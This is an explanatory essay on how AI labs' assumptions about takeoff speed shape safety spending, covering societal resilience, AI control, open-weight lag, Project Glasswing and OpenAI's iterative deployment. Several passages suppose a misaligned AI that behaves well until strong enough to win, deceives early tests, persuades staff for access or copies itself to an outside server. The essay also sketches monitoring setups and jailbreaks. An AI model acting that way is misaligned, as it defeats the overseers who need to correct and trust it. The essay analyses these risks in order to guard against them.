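# How AI labs' takeoff scenarios shape their safety investments

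## What a takeoff scenario is and what labs can invest in

In the study of AI risk, takeoff is the period between AI that roughly matches human ability and AI far beyond it. Nobody has yet seen a complete takeoff, so anyone who plans for one has to work from a takeoff scenario, a description of how long the period might last, how smoothly it might proceed and how much of the world might change. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called AI labs. Each devotes some of its money and staff to safety, and how useful that investment is depends a good deal on which scenario turns out to be right.

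A simple example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Labs find jailbreaks and patch them in the next version, and *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, points out that this approach suits a slow takeoff much better than a fast one. A lab that expects warnings before serious danger can keep working this way, and would spend its safety budget on monitoring how customers use the model, paying outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and releasing fixes quickly. A lab that expects no warning would be foolish to do the same, since the first serious vulnerability might do its damage before anyone could fix it. That lab would pay for methods that work from the first day, or for the means to hold the model back.

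The same split applies to research. The essay *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* starts with a world where AI is a huge business before it becomes dangerous. Many problems of controlling it then appear early, in ordinary products, and companies pay to solve them. Researchers who worry about catastrophe should therefore work out which problems industry will neglect. If AI becomes dangerous before it becomes a huge business, these researchers will have to do most of the work themselves.

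### Four questions inside "fast or slow"

The usual question of whether takeoff will be fast or slow combines at least four questions, and someone can consistently answer "fast" to one and "slow" to another.

The simplest measure of takeoff speed is calendar time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, measure takeoff from near-human AI to AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas. They call it fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank RAND, describes the scale that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2014, in which a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. A two-year takeoff is therefore slow on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's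 scale but moderate on Bostrom's.

Takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. Progress is discontinuous when capability jumps by far more than the growth in computing power and research effort would predict. Otherwise it is continuous. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives the example of generative adversarial networks, an early kind of image generator. In 2014 these networks produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces; by late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic. No project leapt ahead. Each paper made small improvements on the last and used more computing power. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this sort of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. It discusses researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and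 become significantly superhuman within a year after that.

The smoothness of a takeoff matters to a safety team because it determines whether tests on today's model carry over to the next one. A model might behave well only while it is too weak to get away with misbehaving. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* argues that if each new system is slightly stronger than the last, the systems doing the monitoring are nearly as strong as the ones they watch. The lab can then shut down bad systems as they appear, and a failure looks more like a botched product launch than a seizure of power. If one system might leap ahead of everything else, the lab has to get that system's aims right the first time.

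Smooth progress can still be unsafe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a gap G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is the capability of AI at time t and C_control(t) is the capability of the means of controlling it. The gap widens whenever AI capability rises faster than control capability, even if neither jumps. A widening gap may still be small, because its growth depends on how far the two rates differ and for how long. A system can also be under inadequate control without any acceleration.

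Diffusion is the speed at which AI spreads through organizations such as firms, hospitals and ministries. Sarma and colleagues treat it as a separate dispute from takeoff, because AI could speed up AI research inside a lab well before the economy shows much sign of it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models a case of this kind, in which AI takes over AI research and improves its own algorithms and data. It estimates about a 60% chance that this would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. These estimates count only software improvements, so they don't depend on anyone building factories or signing up customers.

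Meanwhile the world outside could look much as before. In a debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and gloomiest writers on AI risk, asked what good it does to design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day when design time is no longer the main obstacle to getting vaccines out. It is an open question whether such obstacles would still slow down very capable AI. *My AI Opinions* weighs regulation, a strong reason to expect a long lag, against the possibility that a sufficiently able AI could install itself, doing the work of the IT department that a company would otherwise have to hire.

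The last question is how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to get an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. This has nothing to do with speed. *AI Radar #27* observes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, agree that AI will be transformative but disagree about how likely it is to go disastrously wrong. If alignment is easy, a lab might get through a fast takeoff with ordinary care. If it is hard enough, warnings don't help much. In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky imagines operators who notice an early sign of deception, back off and try to fix the system, but fail. His pessimism is therefore based on the difficulty of alignment at least as much as on speed, and evidence of smooth progress would address only part of it.

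### How "slow" came to mean something quick

The idea behind most fast scenarios dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The mechanism is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors and each advance helps produce the next.

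The argument about pace took its modern form in 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades and no single moment marks the change. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human to vastly superhuman within a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

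Alignment researcher Paul Christiano then redefined "slow takeoff" in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse versions of very powerful AI first, and those will already transform the world. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Output currently doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. A four-year doubling requires about 19% annual growth and a one-year doubling requires 100%, so even a slow takeoff involves growth more than six times as fast as today's. Christiano expected a slow takeoff but gave a fast one about one chance in three.

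The test awkwardly combines three of the four questions into one number, since world output depends on how quickly AI improves, how smoothly it improves, and whether anyone gets to use it. If regulators kept AI out of most industries through ten years of steady laboratory progress, and it then broke through everywhere at once, the takeoff would count as "fast". Yudkowsky expected something close to this, in which growth stays near 5% a year and then the world ends, with no boom in between. He accepted that people can always find precursors in hindsight, but denied that 95% of the technology must bring even 10% of the impact.

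The vocabulary has caused confusion ever since. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complained in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024) that policymakers will hear "slow" and think of distant dates. A smooth takeoff could well be faster in calendar time, because AI starts speeding up AI research early instead of near the end. Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead. It is safer to use "fast" and "slow" for calendar time and "continuous" and "discontinuous" for the shape of the curve. Good's idea came back into wide use in 2026, when an Anthropic post sketching three possible futures for AI-driven research set off an argument about how near self-improvement is, as *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) reports.

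### The safety bets

A safety bet is an investment in one line of safety work whose value depends on how AI arrives. Seven such bets account for most of the safety work labs do or propose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the technical ones as part of Google DeepMind's plan for AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks).

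Societal resilience is society's ability to withstand, recover from and adapt to harm from AI, whichever company or country the AI came from. For example, a lab can use its models to find and patch security holes in power grid software before attackers exploit them. Better public health plans also build resilience, though they are mostly the responsibility of governments.

Alignment training is meant to give a model the right aims. The trainer rewards good behaviour and penalises bad, which works only while somebody can tell the two apart. People struggle to do that once a model is better than they are at the task; Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Scalable oversight is an attempt to solve this problem by using AI to help with the judging. In one version, two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in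 each other's answers.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. If it worked well enough, it could detect hidden aims in a model that passes every test, or show whether a model's stated reasons for an answer are the real ones.

AI control covers measures meant to prevent serious harm even if training has failed and the model is misaligned. The measures are modeled on how companies guard against disloyal employees, and include narrow permissions, logs and a sealed-off work environment. Monitoring is the largest part of AI control. A cheap system screens everything the model does and passes suspicious cases to a more capable, more expensive one. Labs also monitor users to catch people trying to misuse a model.

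Automated safety research means using AI to do safety work, so that safety can keep pace if AI is also doing capabilities work. Opinions differ on how central this should be. Shah and colleagues treat it as a way to accelerate alignment research, and contrast their approach with that of OpenAI, which made automation its focus in 2022.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model, usually without the lab's monitoring. Labs can secure the weights by limiting how many people can access them without a second person's involvement, hardening the computers that hold them and, where possible, keeping them encrypted even during use.

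The ability to slow or stop AI development is the least technical investment. It includes a lab's own means of halting a training run or withdrawing a model, and agreements that would get rivals to do the same. Without such agreements, one lab's restraint may achieve little. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the researcher Daniel Eth on the difference between slowing and stopping. He compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine to a car already going 65 miles an hour.

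### Reading a scenario off a plan

Some labs write down their assumptions. Shah and colleagues list theirs and explain how each one shapes their plan. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour protections that they can add quickly to current training methods. They think AI might speed up AI research until people have very little time to react, so they expect to hand some safety tasks to AI. They do not expect AI progress to stop at human ability, so they do not rely on human overseers alone. They also assume that capability will not make large jumps unless its inputs do too. Their plan to test as they go would make little sense without that assumption.

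Most plans come without such a list, so one has to infer it by asking what must be true for the plan to work. If a lab's whole plan is to release a model, watch what goes wrong and fix it in the next version, the first failures have to be small enough to survive and visible enough to notice, and the fix has to be ready before a much stronger model is. Those are claims about smoothness and calendar time. Enough people must also use the model for failures to show up (diffusion), and the failures must be fixable once found (difficulty). Together, these claims make up the lab's implicit scenario.

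The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies the same reasoning to government. Policing fraudulent claims about AI fits the view that the technology is overhyped, redesigning institutions fits the view that it is powerful but normal, and guarding data centres fits the view that it might escape control. The questions the Federation recommends asking about any proposal include whether the evidence that could change the plan will arrive in time, which is especially useful for labs to ask.

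Inferring a lab's expected takeoff scenario from its investments has limits. Some investments, such as protecting model weights from theft, make sense in almost any scenario, so they reveal little about which one the lab expects. A lab may also pay for monitoring because its customers or regulators demand it, regardless of the takeoff it expects. And a plan shows what must be true for it to succeed, which may differ from what its makers believe. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* acknowledges, for example, that its author kept implicitly assuming a fast takeoff even after being mostly persuaded that takeoff would be slow.

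## The gradual-diffusion view and its bet on societal resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change the economy over decades, about as slowly as electricity did, however quickly the models improve. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They call this view their median expectation, decline to put a probability on it, and do not cover military AI.

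If the gradual-diffusion view is right, much of the most useful safety work lies outside the labs, in the hospitals, banks and software projects that AI might be used to attack.

### Why a capability takes decades to have its effect

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four steps. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, and it may require firms to reorganize and legislators to change the law. Each step has its own speed limit, so faster invention does little to speed up the others.

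Innovation is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving yields better data. That loop has taken over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Medicine has the same problem. The health software company Epic built a sepsis prediction tool that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't spotted it yet.

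Even when a product is free, adoption is slow because people have to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Diffusion is slower still. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little effect on productivity statistics. The gains came after factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

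The 2024 survey is old by now, and electricity is only one precedent. AI that could install itself would also shorten delays caused by a shortage of skilled labour, though it would do less about licensing, liability, or a hospital's reluctance to trust something it can't check. The economic data up to spring 2026 fit the forecast of gradual diffusion. Derek Thompson, a journalist who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about safety, accepts their view of the labour market because growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. But these figures are also consistent with diffusion being about to speed up, so they are fairly weak evidence about the next ten years.

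Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research will suddenly take off by itself, because they think the field crowds around popular ideas and they expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually. But they say their argument about economic impact would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. Rapid progress on benchmarks is therefore poor evidence against their economic forecast. It is a much bigger problem for their assumption that the risks of AI, like the benefits, arise mainly when people deploy it and hardly at all while a lab is developing it.

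### Defending downstream of the model

Labs guard against misuse largely by training models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will always be brittle, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model usually lacks. Suppose a criminal collects public information about a company's employee, uses a model to write the employee a persuasive email, and then uses the password that the employee gives away. The model can't tell the email from marketing. Giving the model more context, such as the user's personal data, would create a new security vulnerability.

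Proponents of the gradual-diffusion view would put the main defences against phishing downstream of the model, where the attack reaches its target. Email filters catch suspicious messages, browsers block malicious sites, and staff learn to recognise fraudulent emails. These defences work much the same way whether a person or a model wrote the email. Proponents still see a use for refusal training, mainly to hinder casual offenders.

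Societal resilience extends this idea to AI risk in general, with most of the work done before any harm occurs. They argue against the alternative, nonproliferation, which uses export controls, licences, or bans on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They think it is nearly unenforceable because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, the cost of training keeps falling, and rich states can afford it anyway. Enforcement would therefore have to become steadily more draconian.

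They also think that keeping models scarce would do harm even if it worked. Everything would then depend on a few companies' models, so a flaw in one would leave systems everywhere vulnerable, much as worms spread through the world's Windows computers in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have the access that deep safety research requires. And if the weights leaked, a society that had relied on scarcity would have few other defenses ready.

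"AI as Normal Technology" argues that drastic measures make things worse if AI is a normal technology. Containing a superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, calls for concentrating control over AI in a few hands. But if AI is normal, the main dangers come from people using it for their own ends, including cybercrime, undermining democracy and ordinary profit-seeking that widens inequality. Concentrated control makes several of these dangers worse, and society would suffer that harm even if no superintelligence ever appeared. Proposals to halt AI development altogether are presumably the extreme case of such measures.

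The claim is conditional, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept the mirror image of it. They sort resilience measures into four groups, three of which they think would help whatever AI turns out to be:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets
- building capacity, for instance technical expertise in government and research on AI risks
- direct preparations, such as early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and AI tools for defenders

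The remaining group includes open model releases, more competition between developers, and spreading authority over several regulators. These would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice is reasonable for regulators, whose powers a legislature can rearrange, but it doesn't work for open weights, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask policymakers to prefer measures that do no harm if the assumptions behind them fail, and by that standard open releases look like the weakest item on their list.

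### Attackers do not wait for adoption

Thompson argued that AI's dangers are emergent and unknown in advance even to its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. In a May 2026 sequel, Kapoor and Narayanan replied that their arguments about jobs and misuse were separate, and that only the one about jobs rests on slow diffusion. Misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. An attacker can start using a new model on the day it comes out, without going through procurement, training staff or getting a regulator's approval.

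This is an important concession to the faster scenarios. Slow diffusion does not protect against misuse and may well make it worse, since the victims are often the organizations that adopt new technology most slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended.

Their optimism about defence comes mainly from the history of software security. For years, fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of odd inputs into software to see what breaks, have been better than people at finding certain flaws. Anyone could download them, and they became standard tools for defenders, who know their own systems better and have fuller access to them. The sequel acknowledges that the early internet was insecure, and for a while 15-year-olds could knock large commercial websites offline. This ended mainly because software improved and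 flaws were patched faster, helped by payments to people who reported them, and nobody had to restrict access to computers.

The sequel also explains why nuclear weapons are a poor model for AI policy. Nonproliferation has been enormously costly but more or less enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. They allow that restricting access might help in the short run. But if it can delay access by only a few months, they think the urgent task is to use those months to prepare.

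### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Project Glasswing came close to testing that advice. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release and gave it to about 50 partners so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Withholding the model was a mild form of nonproliferation, meant to allow time to build resilience.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Separately, Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers, and it flagged 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers, nearly all of them from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were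 real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

Maintainers of open-source projects had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs that Anthropic had reported to them. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic concluded that progress in software security used to depend on finding flaws but now depends on how quickly people can check, disclose and patch them.

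In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it odd that so few of the flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures without details. Withholding details is conventional, since the industry normally gives developers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of that period remained. Anthropic thinks it missed some patches that maintainers made quietly, which accounts for part of the low number of patches, but it admits that the rest reflects a real overload. The headline total of ten thousand flaws is harder for outsiders to judge because it consists mostly of flaws that partners found in their own software.

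The bottleneck is partly organizational. Business customers using a publicly available Claude model patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to go through volunteers. But a patch only helps once users install it, and users now have more to install. Microsoft's monthly batch of security fixes covered roughly 1,093 flaws in November 2026, according to myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026), and October's was larger.

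### How long the head start lasts

Glasswing's value depends on how soon attackers get a comparable model. This is usually estimated from how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because users can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days, or about three months, for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had been 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. The measure excludes models that labs have built but not released.

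Open models' lag behind closed ones looked longer in hacking ability. In October, the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). The best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index was then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), between closed models from March and April that scored 157 and 162. The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

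The two measurements don't establish that hacking ability always takes longer to spread, because they cover different models. Kimi's weights came out after Epoch AI had done its comparison. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found the reverse pattern in GLM-5.3's predecessor, which matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Estimates also depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with private ones, so public tests may overstate how close open models are to the frontier. Still, all of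 these estimates are under a year, which is roughly what Kapoor and Narayanan's argument needs.

A hospital's patching schedule illustrates how much a head start of this length helps. The installation times and the 30 days to find a flaw are invented. Defenders get a new closed model on day 0 and find a flaw in the hospital's software on day 30. The fix takes two weeks, Anthropic's average for serious bugs, so it is ready on day 44. The hospital then needs 60 days to test and install it on office computers. A scanner takes 180 days, because it can go offline only during planned maintenance and its manufacturer has to approve every change. Attackers can find the same flaw once an open-weight model catches up.

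| Equipment | Fix installed | If attackers catch up on day 93 (three months) | If attackers catch up on day 183 (six months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office computers | Day 104 | 11 days too late | 79 days in time |
| Scanner | Day 224 | 131 days too late | 41 days too late |

Even with a seven-month lag, the scanner would be 11 days late. Most of the delay comes from the hospital's own procedures, while AI mostly speeds up finding and fixing, which take 44 of the scanner's 224 days. If those steps took no time, the hospital would finish the scanner on day 180, three days ahead of the attackers in the slower case and nearly three months behind them in the faster one.

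The example also understates the hospital's risk, because it assumes that attackers have to find the flaw themselves, when they can use a published fix to locate it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 published security fixes for the Firefox browser that hadn't yet reached users. The model built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. If a Firefox user simply visited a web page, the attacker could read files on the user's computer, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The researchers could not achieve the same result with Chrome.

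Against an attacker who works this way, the hospital's danger starts on day 44, when the fix comes out, and lasts for most of the 60 or 180 days it takes to install. Installing fixes faster shortens that period, as do precautions that don't depend on any single fix, such as taking the scanner off the internet. Keeping the best models from attackers doesn't shorten it, because a model several months behind is good enough. The evidence on known flaws therefore favours resilience over nonproliferation quite strongly, though delaying attackers' access to the best models helps more against flaws that nobody has found yet.

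Governments have drawn a similar conclusion. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets this as governments accepting that they can no longer confine the AI capabilities that enable such attacks to well-meaning users.

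Whether society can absorb the attacks is less clear. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued early in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from the start. GLM-5.3 was by then about as capable, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of harm. October then brought a run of critical flaws in widely used software such as GitLab, along with an increase in reported hacks, and people in the industry called it "Black October". At the end of the month Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his claim, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" may understate an expensive and forced change in how everyone handles software. He took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, but a system in the early stage of failure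 would look the same. In November Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, relayed a warning from Britain's cybersecurity agency of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months.

### Biosecurity and the order desk

Defence against biological attack should suit the resilience approach better, because the attacker has to obtain physical things. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that besides knowing how to make a pathogen, an attacker needs materials, specialized equipment, and practical skills that people rarely write down. AI may help with the knowledge, but each of the other requirements gives defenders a place to intervene.

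Kapoor and Narayanan's leading example is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which laboratories commonly buy from companies that make it to order. A company that screens compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, checks who the customer is, and refuses or investigates anything suspicious. This works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. Kapoor and Narayanan would also track dangerous materials more closely and have trusted experts use AI to try to get past the safeguards.

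Relying on models to refuse harmful requests looks much less promising with open-weight models. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison. Even if a lab trained its own models to refuse every such question, a determined attacker would use a different model.

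Screening DNA orders protects very little unless nearly every supplier does it, because an attacker can order from a company that doesn't screen. Patching doesn't have this weakness, since a hospital that patches its computers protects them even if other hospitals don't patch theirs. Getting nearly every supplier to screen probably requires legislation. But there are far fewer DNA suppliers than computers, so governments could plausibly get them all to screen, while it is hard to imagine anyone getting every computer patched.

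### What survives a fast takeoff

A fast takeoff leaves less time to prepare. Suppose AI research speeds up threefold and open-weight developers stay the same amount of progress behind. A three-month lag would shrink to one month, but the hospital would need as long as ever to update its scanner. If instead only the leading labs have the AI that does the research, open-weight developers might fall further behind. Defenders would then have a longer head start, but whoever controls the leading model would have more power. In both cases, a fix keeps its value if the hospital has already installed it, but not if it is still awaiting approval. AI might help to install defences as well as design them, which is part of OpenAI's case for building defensive AI, but it can't easily speed up a manufacturer's approval or a new law on DNA screening.

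Resilience therefore protects reasonably well against human misuse in a fast takeoff, provided the defences are already in place. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the same downstream defences also protect against misaligned AI, but people designed those defences against attackers of roughly human ability. A misaligned superintelligence might find flaws that no defender had thought of, persuade employees to give it access, or behave well until it was strong enough to win. Screening would also have gaps, because a list of known dangerous sequences does not help against a new one.

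Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the word "superintelligence" conflates intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They expect AI capabilities to keep growing without limit, but think society can still refuse to give AI that power. Organizations let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had told it to hurry would be taken out of service the same day. They regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it as well as commit it. Defenders can also examine a model's internals, which no one can do with a human suspect. They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

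This reply is convincing for a system that has to earn its position through ordinary adoption, but much less so for a system inside a lab. A lab that uses AI to do AI research gives it access to code and computers long before a hospital would trust it with a patient, so the process of earning trust is shortest where the most capable models are. A deceptive system would also try to pass the early tests. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 point about criminals applies here too, since a misaligned model that had copied itself to an outside server wouldn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it.

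Defenders' AI can catch an attacker's AI only if the two are fairly close in ability, so a discontinuous jump might leave the defenders' tools far too weak. Hardened systems would probably still slow a superintelligence down and make it leave more traces, and it would still need someone to synthesize DNA for it. The usefulness of these obstacles depends on whether anyone can use the delay to shut it down.

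Societal resilience is most useful under gradual diffusion, when institutions have years to prepare. It is nearly as useful under continuous progress at a moderate pace, because institutions can learn from early attacks which systems are weak while the damage is still limited. In a fast takeoff, it protects against misuse to the extent that it is already in place. It offers little more than delay against an abrupt leap to a misaligned superintelligence.

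The gradual-diffusion view is based on institutions changing slowly, but resilience has to spread through those same institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the US federal government is bad at, whereas restricting a few AI companies may take only an executive order. A lab can find flaws, write fixes and give its best model to defenders first, but it can't make a hospital install the fixes or use the model.

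## The continuous-progress view and its bet on learning from deployed systems

People who expect continuous progress think a lab's release decisions are among its best safety tools. The lab controls when a model comes out, who gets it, and how closely the lab monitors its use. If each generation of AI is a moderate step up from the last, the failures of today's model are good evidence about how the next one will fail, and a lab that doesn't release its models collects much less of that evidence.

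OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published plans based on this view in 2025, but they meant different things by "continuous". The difference matters if AI speeds up its own development.

### How a product launch becomes a safety measure

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a 2025 statement of its principles, OpenAI says it used to picture AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

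If AI progress is discontinuous, a lab can learn little from today's models about the one that follows the jump in capability, so it can only rehearse. It does this by treating a weak model with far more caution than its apparent abilities call for, and learning what it can from the exercise.

If AI progress is continuous, the current model is a weaker version of the next one, so a lab can release it, watch how people use and misuse it, and apply the lessons to the next model's safeguards. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and says it also gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit from AI sooner.

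On the continuous-progress view, deploying a model counts as a safety measure, because a lab that withholds it knows less when it builds the next generation. OpenAI says that people who expected a sudden jump thought releasing ChatGPT made AGI more dangerous, while those who expected steady progress thought it was a chance to learn.

OpenAI's statement recommends monitoring and outside testing, as one would expect from a lab with this view, but also several layers of safeguards, so that a failure in one need not cause harm. Releasing models to learn from them also suits the company's commercial strategy, as The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

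OpenAI does put limits on learning from deployment. It says that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and it expects that some future models may be too risky to release normally. It might then restrict a model to trusted users, or release tools the model has made while keeping the model itself in-house. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. So learning from deployment is mainly a method for models that aren't yet very dangerous, and OpenAI has to understand the risks of more dangerous models in advance.

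Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, broadly supports iterative deployment for current models. But in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* he argues that it is a good policy only if the lab uses it partly to work out when to stop. He also thinks OpenAI's account of ChatGPT leaves out its main effect, a huge increase in interest in AI and spending on it. This omission is serious because a release that teaches a lab something about safety may also bring in money and rivals that shorten the time it has to apply the lesson.

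### The argument over GPT-2

OpenAI cited its decision to at first withhold GPT-2, a language model from February 2019, for fear of misuse as an example of discontinuous thinking. In hindsight the caution looks excessive, because GPT-2 could write only a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense.

Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later headed policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. He said the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and he said none of this depended on expecting AGI to arrive in a jump.

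The documents from 2019 mostly support him. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which Brundage co-wrote, describes a staged release that left time between models to analyse the risks and benefits as the models got larger. When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 that November, it explained what it had learned. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions. The medium version scored 6.07 out of 10, the next size up 6.72, and the largest 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest. Another partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it.

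By November, other developers had already released larger language models, which weakened the case for holding GPT-2 back. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, because it wanted to give the developers of future powerful models a test case. This decision fits OpenAI's later account better, since it was a rehearsal even if nobody involved expected a sudden jump in capability. The 2025 statement treats practising for a more dangerous model and learning from the current one as separate safety programmes, but one programme can evidently do both.

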